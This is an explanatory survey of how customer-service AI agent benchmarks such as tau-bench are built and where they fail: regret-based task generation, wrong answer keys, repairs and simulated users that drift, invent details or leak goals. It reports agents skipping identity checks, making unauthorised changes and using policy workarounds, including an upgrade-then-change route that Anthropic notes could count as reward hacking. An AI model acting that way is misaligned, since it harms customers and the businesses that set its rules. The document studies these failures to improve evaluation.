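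Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this problem with mazes instead of customers. One program, the adversary, placed the walls, the starting point and the goal, and an agent had to find its way. When the adversary's reward was simply the negative of the agent's score, it had every incentive to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded it for the agent's regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score:

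regret(θ) = max<sub>π</sub> U<sub>θ</sub>(π) − U<sub>θ</sub>(agent),

where θ is the task, π ranges over all possible ways of acting and U<sub>θ</sub> is the score on that task. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, there are three cases:

| Task | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the agent fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
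| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from an impossible task, so it has to find tasks that some agent could complete but the agent being tested cannot.

Using regret also changes what the agent learns. In an example from the paper, a cautious strategy scores 0 in each of two environments, while a bolder one scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A trainer who looks only at the worst score would choose the cautious strategy, because 0 is better than −1. A trainer who minimises the largest regret would choose the bolder one, because the cautious strategy has a regret of 100 in the first environment and the bolder one has a regret of only 1 in the second.

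Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this, but the argument is short when scores are 0 and 1. Suppose some strategy succeeds on every solvable task. Its regret is 0 on every task, while any strategy that fails a solvable task has a regret of 1 there. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects a strategy that fails no solvable task, and impossible tasks don't affect the choice.

Nobody knows the best achievable score for an arbitrary maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent, called the antagonist. In each round the adversary builds a maze and both agents attempt it several times. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's best score minus the first agent's average score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the first agent learns to reduce it. If the score includes a bonus for speed, the adversary does best with the easiest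 maze that the first agent fails, so the mazes get harder as the agent improves.

Agents trained with this method reached the goal in 40% of trials on a hand-designed labyrinth they had not seen in training, compared with 10% for agents trained against the purely hostile adversary and none for agents trained on random layouts. On a second maze, they succeeded in 18% of trials, while the other two groups never did. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once Dennis and colleagues removed the limits on how hard it could push, the hostile adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-based one kept the task feasible.

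A recorded and replayed solution makes the antagonist unnecessary. If the solution earns the full reward of 1, the best achievable score is 1, and the regret is 1 − r, where r is the agent's reward. The adversary can then go back to making the agent fail, provided that it only uses tasks with a proved solution. This method is also more accurate than estimating regret with an antagonist. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, the estimated regret is zero, but a proved solution lets us calculate the true regret of 1.

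With a simulated customer, however, the replay establishes the first term of the regret formula only if the customer supplies the facts and keeps to the goal. An adversary that also writes the customer's instructions could create a customer who always hangs up just before the agent can act. The recorded calls would replay correctly and the formula would give a regret of 1, but the true regret would be 0 because no agent could have succeeded. The request would again be impossible, this time because of the customer's behaviour instead of the database. This is why work such as *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to make the user harder to deal with without changing the user's intent.

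The same problem arises for other ways of generating tasks. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the agents' strategies. It uses a purely hostile adversary and suggests regret as a possible way to avoid unsolvable levels. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards its task generator for coming close to a chosen success rate, to keep tasks from being trivial or hopeless. An impossible task has a success rate of zero, so the generator gets little reward for it. But if the chosen rate were one half, a simulated customer who hung up at random in half the conversations would give even a perfect agent exactly that rate.

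### When the right outcome is a refusal

Some tasks deliberately include a request that the agent should refuse. For example, a customer asks an airline to cancel a non-refundable ticket, which the policy forbids. The task is still solvable because the target state is the unchanged database, which the agent can reach by refusing. A task like this can meet all four premises.

Some tasks with a reachable target state are also very easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks. Since the idle agent behaves the same way every time, its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for every k. A second agent, which only printed all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The tasks these agents passed are fair to a capable agent, but an agent that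 never looks at the ticket gets the same credit.

The second telecom check, which tests that a task stays unsolved until every step is complete, doesn't help when the correct response is a pure refusal. Such a task has no steps that change anything, so it counts as solved from the start.

It is also harder to be sure that refusal is the only right outcome, because the author has to rule out every way of completing the task, whereas one working path is enough to prove that a task can be done. Ivan Hernandez, a customer in the shop tasks, wants to remove an air purifier from an order that may not have shipped yet. If that isn't possible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise he wants to keep the order. Under the policy, the agent can't cancel a single item, and refunds go to the original payment method. If he had paid by credit card, the right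 ending would seem to be an unchanged order. But the policy also lets a customer switch a pending order to a gift card with enough balance, and the order then stays pending. The agent might be able to make that switch and then cancel, depending on whether "original" means the card he first used or the one now on the order, which the policy leaves unclear.

In some fields an agent can supply that proof itself. In the *Vero* (2026) benchmark, agents write software and machine-checked proofs that it meets its specification. The benchmark also accepts a proof that no program could meet the specification, or that several requirements can each be met alone but not together. Mei Davis's return and exchange conflict in the same way. But a shop's policy is written in ordinary English, so no program can check such a proof against it.

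The usual way to stop idle agents from passing is to require them to do something visible. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments that change during the task, for example when ticket prices rise, and some of its tasks become impossible. To pass one of these, the agent must recognise that the task cannot be done and tell the user. Another language model reads the whole episode and decides whether the agent has done both. An agent that does nothing now fails, but ordinary code can no longer determine whether an agent has passed.

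*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses a simpler signal. If a required tool is missing, the agent must reply with the word "STOP" and name what is missing. A program can look for the word, although the benchmark also accepts equivalent phrases so that agents don't fail because of their wording. However, the instructions tell the agent to assess whether each task is feasible, so a good score doesn't show that it would check without being told to.

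## What goes wrong when the target state itself is flawed?

Authors sometimes make mistakes when they work out the right tool calls by hand and record them as the answer. The original τ-bench has 165 tasks with answers written this way, 50 for the airline and 115 for the shop. *SABER*, a paper from an Amazon project to stop agents from making harmful changes, reviewed all of them. It estimates that faults in the tasks cap performance at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. Some of the faulty tasks fail agents that did everything right, and an agent can pass others by doing nothing.

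### Answer keys that break the rules

One shop task uses the same order as Mei Davis's, #W2890441. The customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version available, but the recorded call exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. The shop's policy forbids this, because an exchange has to be for a different option of the same product. According to *SABER*, the right replacement is item 3609437808. If the shop's software accepts the recorded call, the target contains an exchange of the item for itself, and if the software rejects it, the target is an unchanged order. An agent that makes the correct exchange fails in both cases because its result matches neither target.

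In one airline task, Ethan Martin's flight was delayed, but he doesn't want to change or cancel his booking. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation. The answer key nevertheless requires the agent to send him a $150 certificate, and the key for a second task has the same error with a $50 certificate. In both tasks, an agent passes only by breaking the policy and sending the recorded amount.

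Other errors are slips in the data. In one target state, a seat is booked for Evelyn Wilson, although the customer asked for Liam Wilson. An agent that books the seat for Liam would fail on the first name alone, even if everything else matched. Another target state includes a charge for two bags that should be free.

Such errors are hard to spot without reading the keys. In July 2025, five months before *SABER* appeared, Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to τ-bench and gave it full marks for verified answers and for having a unique correct end state. They based the mark for verified answers on the manual checks that Yao and colleagues had described.

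### Goals with several right endings

*SABER* found that the instructions for 31 airline tasks and 53 shop tasks gave too little detail. In a typical case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and only one matches the answer key. A careful agent that asks which card to use will pass or fail depending on which one the simulated user picks.

This also makes some failures look worse than they are. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search agents' logs for serious mistakes, and report that agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. They rightly count this among the errors that would be catastrophic in a real business. But if the instruction refers only to "the credit card", a mismatch with the key is no evidence that the agent did anything wrong.

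The missing detail is often something a customer would hardly think to mention. Ivan Smith books a flight that includes three free checked bags, but the original key accepts only a booking with no checked bags. When a shop customer cancels an order, the agent must give a reason. Both "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake" would fit, but the key has only one of them. Another traveller asks for the second-cheapest flights, and two itineraries fit that description.

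*SABER* repairs some of these tasks by extending the customer's text and others by adding the missing endings to the key, which can now list several acceptable sequences of calls. Longer instructions keep the scoring simple but make the customers more exact than most people. A longer key lets the customer stay vague, but whoever writes the task then has to think of every ending. For example, the corrected key for a booking with three passengers accepts 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags, though the passengers could just as well want one bag or two.

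### Routes that the author did not foresee

Even a precise goal can have a solution that its author missed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes an example from the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on such tickets, so the correct outcome in the answer key is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found another clause in the policy that lets every passenger change cabin, even in basic economy. It upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights, which the policy allows in the higher cabin. The customer paid more but got the dates he wanted. The program scored the episode as a failure.

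The failure belongs to the task, because the agent has only the written policy to go by, and that policy permits both steps. *SABER* supports this reading, since its rule for another airline task is that a basic economy passenger should upgrade to economy before changing flights. The key does have some justification. An airline that sells a cheap ticket with no changes presumably wants the restriction to hold, and the upgrade gets around it. Anthropic itself notes that finding clever paths around intended constraints could in other contexts count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a rule or objective in an unintended way. But the airline could rule out the manoeuvre by adding one sentence to the policy.

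If a task's author overlooks a solution that the rules allow, the target state puts capable agents at a disadvantage. A weaker agent reads that basic economy tickets can't be changed, refuses the request, and matches the target. An agent that searches the rules more thoroughly for a way to help is more likely to find the overlooked solution and so miss the target.

### Targets that equal the starting state

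An agent that did nothing would also have left the distressed customer's booking in the state that the answer key requires. Zhu and colleagues tested a do-nothing agent, and it passed 19 airline tasks (38%) and 7 shop tasks. Their other agent, which printed all the data, passed 20 airline tasks and 11 shop tasks.

Those five extra tasks leave the database unchanged but require the agent to report a fact. In some tasks the required string is as short as "4", which any large printout is bound to contain.

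Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance. That is true for an agent that does nothing, but subtracting 38 points from other agents' scores would not correct them, because a capable agent passes the same tasks by handling them correctly.

The idle agent is still a useful baseline, because some real agents do worse. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard, which uses all 50 airline tasks, lists 13 agents. Four score below the idle agent's 38%, the lowest at 21.3%.

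Correcting the other flaws doesn't remove this one. Once *SABER* removes the certificate from Ethan Martin's key, the target is the same as the starting state, so the idle agent now passes that task. Among the airline corrections, four tasks lose all their database changes this way, while four others gain a change where the original key had none, so the idle agent would probably do about as well on the corrected tasks as on the original ones.

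### The right ending reached the wrong way

The opposite problem occurs when the target is correct but the agent reaches it by breaking a rule, for instance by acting without the customer's consent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in which a caller volunteers a booking reference and the agent changes the booking without checking who is calling. The caller is the right person, so the database ends up correct, but the agent would have done the same for someone who had guessed the reference.

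To see how common such conduct is, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model search complete τ-bench conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and policy workarounds. On Princeton's leaderboard for the curated airline tasks, the share of runs without any violation ranges from 67% for the worst agent to 99% for the best.

These figures don't count undeserved passes, because they also include failed runs. The most common violation is a wrong charge or refund, which the database comparison would usually catch anyway. The language model that judges the conversations can also be mistaken. Still, an agent that breaks a rule in a third of its runs probably breaks one in some of the runs it passes, though the problem is small for the best agents.

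### Three repairs

*SABER* released its corrected tasks as *τ-Bench Verified*. The new version keeps all 165 tasks, clarifies the instructions and lists corrected calls for 24 airline tasks and 18 shop tasks.

These counts overstate how many tasks had a wrong target. Eight of the 18 shop corrections concern only lookups, or the order of calls that don't depend on one another. One correction, for instance, allows two cancellations to come in either order. When the checking program compares final databases, an agent that used the other order would have passed even before the correction.

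A few of the corrections are also open to dispute. In one task, a user named Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a flight and says someone at the airline already approved this over the phone. Under the original key, the agent should only look up his booking, while under the corrected key it should cancel it. But the agent has only his word for the approval, and the original author may well have wanted to test whether the agent would give in.

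In another task, a customer has several flights on the same day. *SABER* removes the cancellation from the key because the agent must first ask which one to cancel. Asking first is a sound rule, but the key describes only the final state of the database. If the customer answers and the agent cancels the right flight, the database no longer matches the key. The correction works only if the customer's revised text doesn't specify which flight to cancel.

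Princeton avoided such judgements by leaving out all 24 airline tasks with corrected keys and keeping the other 26. This is safer for anyone who only wants to compare agents, but it also discards some sound tasks, such as one whose only listed fault is that the key gives a single order for updating flights, passenger and bags. Each of the remaining tasks also counts for almost four percentage points of the score.

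The maintainers at Sierra made the third repair themselves. *τ³-bench* includes more than 75 fixes, which are in the airline, shop and banking tasks, according to *tau3 bench*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark. In its *tau2 bench* repository, Sierra says the fixes draw on *SABER*'s analysis. They correct wrong actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, fix impossible constraints and add fallbacks for customers whose first choice isn't available. Sierra's announcement also credits Anthropic with some of the proposed changes, but gives no before-and-after scores.

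| Repair | Method | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-Bench Verified* | Corrects keys and extends instructions | All 50 airline and 115 shop tasks kept |
| Princeton's clean subset | Drops doubtful tasks | 26 of 50 airline tasks kept |
| *τ³-bench* | Corrects tasks in the maintained benchmark | More than 75 fixes |

### How the scores moved

*SABER* ran three models on the old and the new tasks. These are their success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, without the safeguards that *SABER* proposes:

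| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Shop, original | Shop, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

GPT-5 rose from last place to first on the airline tasks, gaining almost 34 points. On the original tasks, only six points separated the three models, a gap that chance could easily produce with 50 tasks and three runs. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 leads Qwen3-Thinking by 20 points, which chance would rarely produce, so the original tasks had hidden a real difference. On the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 overtook GPT-5 by less than one point, so the two are best treated as equal.

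A little arithmetic shows how bad keys can reorder agents. Let f be the share of tasks with a wrong target, s an agent's success rate on the sound tasks, and w the rate at which it happens to hit a wrong target. Its score is then

score = (1 − f) × s + f × w.

If 30% of the targets are wrong (f = 0.3), a perfect agent that never hits a wrong target scores 70%. Two agents that succeed on 90% and 80% of the sound tasks score 63% and 56%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to seven. Now suppose the second agent sends enough forbidden certificates to hit 30% of the wrong targets. Its score rises to 65%, above the better agent's 63%.

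It is unclear whether something like this held GPT-5 back, because *τ-Bench Verified* changed the customers' instructions and the keys at the same time, and *SABER* gives no scores for either change alone.

The repairs also change how much a method appears to help. *SABER*'s safeguards make the agent confirm every change with the user, remind it of the relevant rules beforehand and trim old material from the conversation. They raised GPT-5's success rate by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks, but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. For Qwen3-Thinking, the gain grew from 14.0 points to 19.7. *SABER* states that the gains are consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but its figures show this in only four of the six combinations of model and domain.

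Rabanser and colleagues compared the full airline set with the clean subset across more models and found higher success rates on the subset for every model. The top score on Princeton's leaderboard is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. If the same agent earned both scores, it would have passed about a third of the 24 discarded tasks. An agent that passed a third of those and all 26 clean tasks would score about 68% on the full set, close to *SABER*'s estimate of the ceiling.

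Calibration, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, improved the most. This makes sense, because an agent that solves a task and says it is sure looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as failed.

Removing the doubtful tasks did not reliably make agents more consistent from run to run. *SABER* had argued that vague instructions add to the variation in results, and in single tasks they must. But if vague instructions were the main reason that agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, consistency should have visibly improved. Most of the inconsistency must therefore come from the agents or the simulated users.

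### Which older scores are hard to interpret

Airline scores from the original 50 tasks are the most doubtful. The doubts extend to τ²-bench, since *SABER* found the same faults in that benchmark's airline and shop tasks. Shop scores are less affected, as the three models gained 3 to 9 points on those tasks, compared with 9 to 34 on the airline tasks. These particular errors don't carry over to the telecom tasks, because those have status assertions and solutions that a program has replayed.

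Score differences near the ceiling are the least reliable. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, which collects published results for 23 models, ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, at 70.0%. That may be about as well as an agent can do without breaking the rules, so a later model with the same score could be much better. A higher score on the original tasks wouldn't prove that a model is better, because an agent can also gain points by matching wrong answer keys.

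The official τ-bench repository included a "few-shot" agent, whose instructions contain worked examples of conversations. Kapoor and colleagues discovered from their logs that some of these examples came from the test itself. They left the agent's results out of their analysis, although they had already paid for the runs, and Princeton removed the results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025. Scores that other groups obtained with the same agent have the same problem. An agent that has seen test examples may have learned wrong answers as well as right ones, so its score could exceed the highest score an agent can reach without seeing them.

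Readers need to know which version of the tasks a recent result used. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.9% on OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* in October 2026. That score would be ten points above the estimated ceiling on the original tasks, but unremarkable on the repaired ones. The benchmark's name doesn't identify the version. EvalScope warns that the repaired release installs under the same package name, "tau2", as the version before it.

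## How do simulated users drift from their goals or contradict them?

Simulated users can lose track of their goals, which Mehri and colleagues illustrate with a case like this one. A customer's hidden goal is to get a refund, and only to the original payment method, but the simulated user agrees when the agent offers store credit. If the shop's policy allows store credit, the agent made a permitted offer and the user accepted it. But the target state requires a refund to the customer's card, so the episode scores 0 and the failure counts against the agent.

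A simulated user contradicts its hidden goal when it says or does something the goal rules out, such as agreeing to the credit. A user drifts when it gradually forgets, confuses or gives up parts of its goal during the conversation, which often leads to a contradiction. *Drift No More?* (2025) reproduces a τ-bench conversation with a traveller whose instructions include withholding a date of birth. The traveller's early messages fit the instructions, but a later one gives the date.

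### Five kinds of failure

Mehri and colleagues read about 50 randomly selected conversations (52 according to their text, 50 according to the caption of their table) and sorted the users' failures by hand:

| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | The goal is to return one item and exchange another, but the user asks to return both |
| Contradiction | 23% | The goal says that the user doesn't have the credit card details, but the user makes some up when the booking requires them |
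| Wrongful termination | 21% | The user ends the conversation before the agent has replied, or keeps talking until the limit |
| Poor length management | 12% | A user with several flights to book runs out of turns before booking them all |
| Misprioritisation | 11% | The user keeps pressing for something impossible and never gets to the rest of the goal |

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how many conversations went wrong. The sample is also too small to rank the last two kinds. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, played the users, and stronger models may fail in different proportions. Larger models also failed, though. Mehri and colleagues scored models of up to 72 billion parameters on each part of their goals and found failure rates of 10% to 40%.

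The agent is partly responsible for some of these failures. An agent that asks for one detail per message can use up the turns however well the user manages them. The automatic scoring partly accounts for this by marking an objective as "attempted" if the user tried but something outside its control prevented it from succeeding.

An end-state check can't distinguish the simulated user's mistakes from the agent's. A confused user typically causes a wrong write to the database, and one that leaves early causes a missing write.

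### Human annotation of τ²-bench

Barres and colleagues checked the simulated users of τ²-bench by hand, using conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation and judged whether every user turn followed the general guidelines for simulated users, followed the task's instructions, used the user's tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently.

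They called an error task-critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and task-benign if the task remained solvable. They found the following numbers of errors:

| | Airline (100 conversations) | Shop (50) | Telecom (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules of turn-taking or dialogue flow | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Left out a constraint | 11 | 4 | 0 |
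| Ended the conversation too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| Task-critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |

According to the caption of the original table, annotators reported no critical errors in telecom, but the table shows three. The caption must be wrong, because the paper's text also gives the 6% rate and its appendix reproduces one of the cases. In that case, a customer accepts the agent's offer of a transfer to a human and, in the same message, sends the signal that the transfer has happened. The conversation ends before the agent can make the transfer.

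Barres and colleagues conclude that simulated telecom users are much more reliable, and attribute this to their tools. A customer who has to read the signal strength off a mock phone has less opportunity to make things up. The samples are large enough to support a difference in the rate of all errors combined. If the shop and telecom had the same true error rate, a gap as wide as 40% to 16% would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. The gap between the airline and telecom would be even less likely to arise by chance.

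The task-critical errors, the ones that make a test unfair, are too few to support the same conclusion. If the true rates were equal, two samples of 50 would differ by at least as much as six and three about half the time. Even the difference between the airline's 13 in 100 and telecom's 3 in 50 could easily be chance. The true telecom rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. These calculations also treat the conversations as independent, but the airline has only 50 tasks, so some of its 100 conversations must share a task.

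Telecom users never invented a detail or left out a constraint, whereas shop users did so six times in the same number of conversations. This fits the explanation that tools help users stick to the facts. But telecom users ended the conversation too early in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for shop users and 2% for airline users, so their tools didn't help them judge when to stop. If we exclude breaches of turn-taking, which were mostly harmless, shop users made nine errors and telecom users made eight.

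Most of the task-critical errors came from missing constraints or early endings. In one airline conversation, the customer is instructed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight is unavailable. The agent reports that it is unavailable and offers to look for other flights. The customer says yes, thanks the agent and ends the conversation.

Agents' performance in telecom fell by 18% to 25% when they had to work through a customer. Only about 6% of conversations contained a task-critical user error, so most of that drop probably came from the agents' own difficulty in guiding the customer.

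*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, defines critical errors more broadly. It also includes errors that help the agent succeed when it shouldn't, such as when the user reveals information it was supposed to withhold. Its charts combine the errors that help with those that hinder, so its figures for critical errors aren't comparable with those for τ²-bench.

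### Measurements with newer models

In March 2026 Shi and colleagues repeated the exercise for their simulated bank. They randomly drew two conversations for each of the 97 tasks, and two annotators with customer service experience labelled every user message. Of the 194 conversations, 4 (about 2%) contained a task-critical error. They describe this rate as comparable to the one for telecom, and the samples aren't enough to distinguish the two. It is clearly lower than the rates for the airline and the shop. However, they used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and gave it conditional rules for the important moments, so either change could explain the improvement.

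Four later studies find the errors automatically. Three use a judging model, and the fourth compares the tool calls with a script. Each study counts something different.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that handle spoken calls. Before a call is scored, a language model checks whether the simulated caller kept to its goal, and the system reruns the call if it didn't.

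*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that watch short first-person videos. A judging model checks every turn by the simulated user, and one bad turn fails the conversation. The user must stay in the role of the customer, follow instructions, resist persuasion, and correct the agent when it contradicts the facts or goes off topic.

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the repaired shop tasks from τ³-bench. Open-weight models play the customers, and a judging model checks for twelve kinds of error.

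Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, test the simulated user almost in isolation. The user must make a series of travel bookings in a prescribed order, with fallbacks when an option is unavailable. A script determines which requests succeed. The agent only has to turn requests into tool calls, which it does correctly more than 99% of the time. The user passes only if every expected call occurs in the right order with the right details.

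| Study | Model playing the user | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Task-critical errors | 6% to 13% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Conversations with a task-critical error | 2% |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | A speech pipeline | Calls rerun because of user error | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-luna | Conversations with any faulty user turn | 6% |
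| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | Conversations with any faulty user turn | 11% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Open-weight models | Conversations in which the user broke a constraint | 45% |
| Teja and colleagues | Qwen3 235B | Workflows not carried out exactly | 27% |

The 45% is so high partly because it includes breaches that did no harm. In the τ²-bench annotations, too, fewer than a third of the errors made by the shop's users blocked the task. Weaker models also make more mistakes. In the study by Teja and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters completed 25% of the workflows as prescribed, while one with 671 billion completed 85%.

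The 12% figure for spoken calls conflicts with another result in the same paper. Seven reviewers read and listened to 50 airline calls and found that the caller had kept to its goal in every one. At a 12% fault rate, the chance of finding no faulty calls among 50 would be about one in 600. Either the reviewers heard calls that had already passed the automatic check, or the airline callers were unusually reliable, or the judging model is stricter than people. In that last case, error rates from automatic judges may generally be too high.

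When a strong model plays the user from detailed instructions, task-critical errors now seem to occur in a few per cent of conversations. Smaller open-weight models are attractive for training because they are cheap, but the users they play are still much less reliable.

### Trained to be agreeable

Developers train chat models to be helpful to whoever they are talking to, but a simulated customer often has to say no. *CustomerSim* (2026) tests models in the role of retail shoppers and finds that the models frequently accept recommendations that violate the shopper's explicit preferences or dealbreakers. The customer who agrees to store credit makes the same kind of mistake.

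Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this conflict inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and recorded its activations each time. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents being the user. They then compared this direction with the directions for 20 traits typical of an assistant. Most of the trait directions were modestly opposed to it, and "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" were the most opposed.

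This supports the idea that playing a user works against a model's usual habits. It doesn't prove that training created those habits, because Jeong and colleagues examined models that had already been trained.

It also doesn't prove that agreeableness makes users break their instructions. Jeong and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards the user direction and compared four strengths, including no push. If the assistant's habits were the main obstacle, a stronger push should have helped the model express the particular person it was playing. But the strongest push did worst, coming last in 38% to 39% of the comparisons, when chance would give 25%. It made the model more like users in general but less like the one in its instructions. They tested this on maths tutoring, so customer service may differ.

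*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. It argues that the simulations specifically fail to represent people who become less willing to buy during the conversation, rather than simply being too nice. That makes them unrealistic, but it doesn't necessarily make a test unfair. If the hidden goal is to exchange a keyboard, a customer who patiently completes the exchange is doing what the goal requires. One who gives up in annoyance would be more realistic, but could leave a good agent with an unfinished task.

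### Losing the thread

Long conversations are harder for simulated users. Teja and colleagues found that success fell as the number of steps rose, across workflows of 11 to 38 steps. In one of their examples, the user's goal is to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but the user skips to Friday when Monday is unavailable.

Longer conversations contain more opportunities for error, so a falling success rate doesn't by itself show that the user is forgetting anything. A user with a constant 98% chance of getting each step right will complete 11 steps without an error about 80% of the time, but 38 steps only 46% of the time.

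Changing only the wording of the agent's replies provides better evidence. When the agent named the task and said whether it had succeeded, Qwen3 235B, acting as the simulated user, completed 62.8% of the workflows. When the agent also repeated the details of the attempt, such as the car model it had just tried to book, the same simulated user completed 92.8%. The repeated details gave the user a record of what it had already tried.

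The user evidently lost track of its progress rather than its goal. Teja and colleagues tested whether the user was forgetting its goal by repeating the full goal at every turn. If it had been, this should have helped, but success fell from 72.6% to 64.2%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance with 500 workflows in each condition. The goals ran to about 930 words, and repeating them gave the user no information about which options it had already used up. Several of the proposed remedies therefore keep a running record of the user's progress.

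Teja and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the errors in the 137 workflows that Qwen3 235B failed when the agent replied only with success or failure. Half of the errors were steps that the user skipped, took out of order or abandoned too soon for a fallback. In nearly all the rest, the user stopped too early. Nobody checked these labels against human judgement, so the proportions are less certain than the success rates, which come from comparing the calls with the script.

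Simulated users may also gradually lose the user role. In 100 simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, Jeong and colleagues found that the internal signal for "being the user" weakened as the conversation went on. They did not test whether a weaker signal leads simulated users to break more instructions.

### Filling the gaps

An agent may ask for something that the hidden goal doesn't mention. Under the τ²-bench guidelines, the simulated user should treat such information as unknown and never make it up. Yet inventing or misstating details, such as a payment method or the status of an order, accounted for 15 of the 47 errors in the airline conversations. Language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible answer is a more natural continuation than "I don't know."

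If simulated users make things up because their instructions have gaps, they should do so more often in vaguer tasks. *SABER* found too little detail in 62% of the airline tasks and 46% of the shop tasks. Simulated users also made things up more often in the airline tasks, with 15 cases in 100 conversations, compared with 2 in 50 for the shop tasks. But this compares only two domains, and chance could easily produce a difference almost as large as the one between these rates.

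Filling the gaps doesn't stop invention altogether. Zheng and colleagues still found it in 16% of conversations on the repaired shop tasks when the models used the standard τ² instructions. The user that made up credit card details in the study by Mehri and colleagues had no gap to fill, since its goal included an explicit statement that it didn't have them. The agent needed the details to continue, and the user apparently prioritized keeping the conversation going over following its instructions.

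### Pressure from the agent

Even an offer intended to help can lead the simulated user away from its goal. The airline customer should have asked for a human but accepted a search for other flights because the agent had just proposed it.

Teja and colleagues measured how unwanted suggestions from the agent affect success. In one condition, the agent repeated the details of each attempt and, after a failure, suggested one or two alternatives that weren't in the user's goal. Success was 90.0%, compared with 92.8% without the suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. The wording of the agent's reports affected success far more.

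This seems to conflict with the finding that the shoppers accepted products they were supposed to reject, but the kind of goal may explain the difference. In the booking workflows, the instructions always name the next option to try, so the user has a ready answer to any suggestion. A shopper with a list of dealbreakers has to check each offer against the list and then refuse it without an alternative to propose. The suggestions in the workflows were also mild, and put less pressure on the user than an agent that repeats an offer or insists that nothing else is possible.

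### Whose error is it?

A simulated user contradicts its goal only by doing something the goal rules out, as in the store credit case. If a customer has two credit cards and the goal specifies only "the credit card", choosing either one is not an error.

Cases with missing facts are less clear-cut. If Sophia Silva's text lacked her user ID and she made one up, that would be the user's error, but correcting it wouldn't make the task solvable.

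Before they judged the users, Barres and colleagues reviewed the tasks and divided each customer's text into what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know and what to do. *SABER* still found faults in the airline and shop tasks. Gaps in the text may therefore have caused some of the errors that annotators attributed to users, especially the invented details. Gaps can't have caused users to omit constraints, because a user can only omit a constraint that the text contains.

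Newer designs state goals more clearly, which prevents disputes over ambiguous wording, but simulated users can still fail to follow them. Bogavelli and colleagues give each caller a decision tree that settles its choices in advance, so any departure from the tree is clearly the caller's error. Zheng and colleagues used tasks that Sierra had already repaired, and their users still broke constraints in nearly half of the conversations.

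## How do simulated users leak their hidden goals?

A simulated user leaks when it reveals parts of its hidden goal earlier or more fully than its instructions allow. In *Drift No More?*, for example, a simulated traveller gave the date of birth that its instructions said to withhold. A leak may let a poor agent pass, while other user errors, such as inventing a card number or hanging up early, may cause a good agent to fail.

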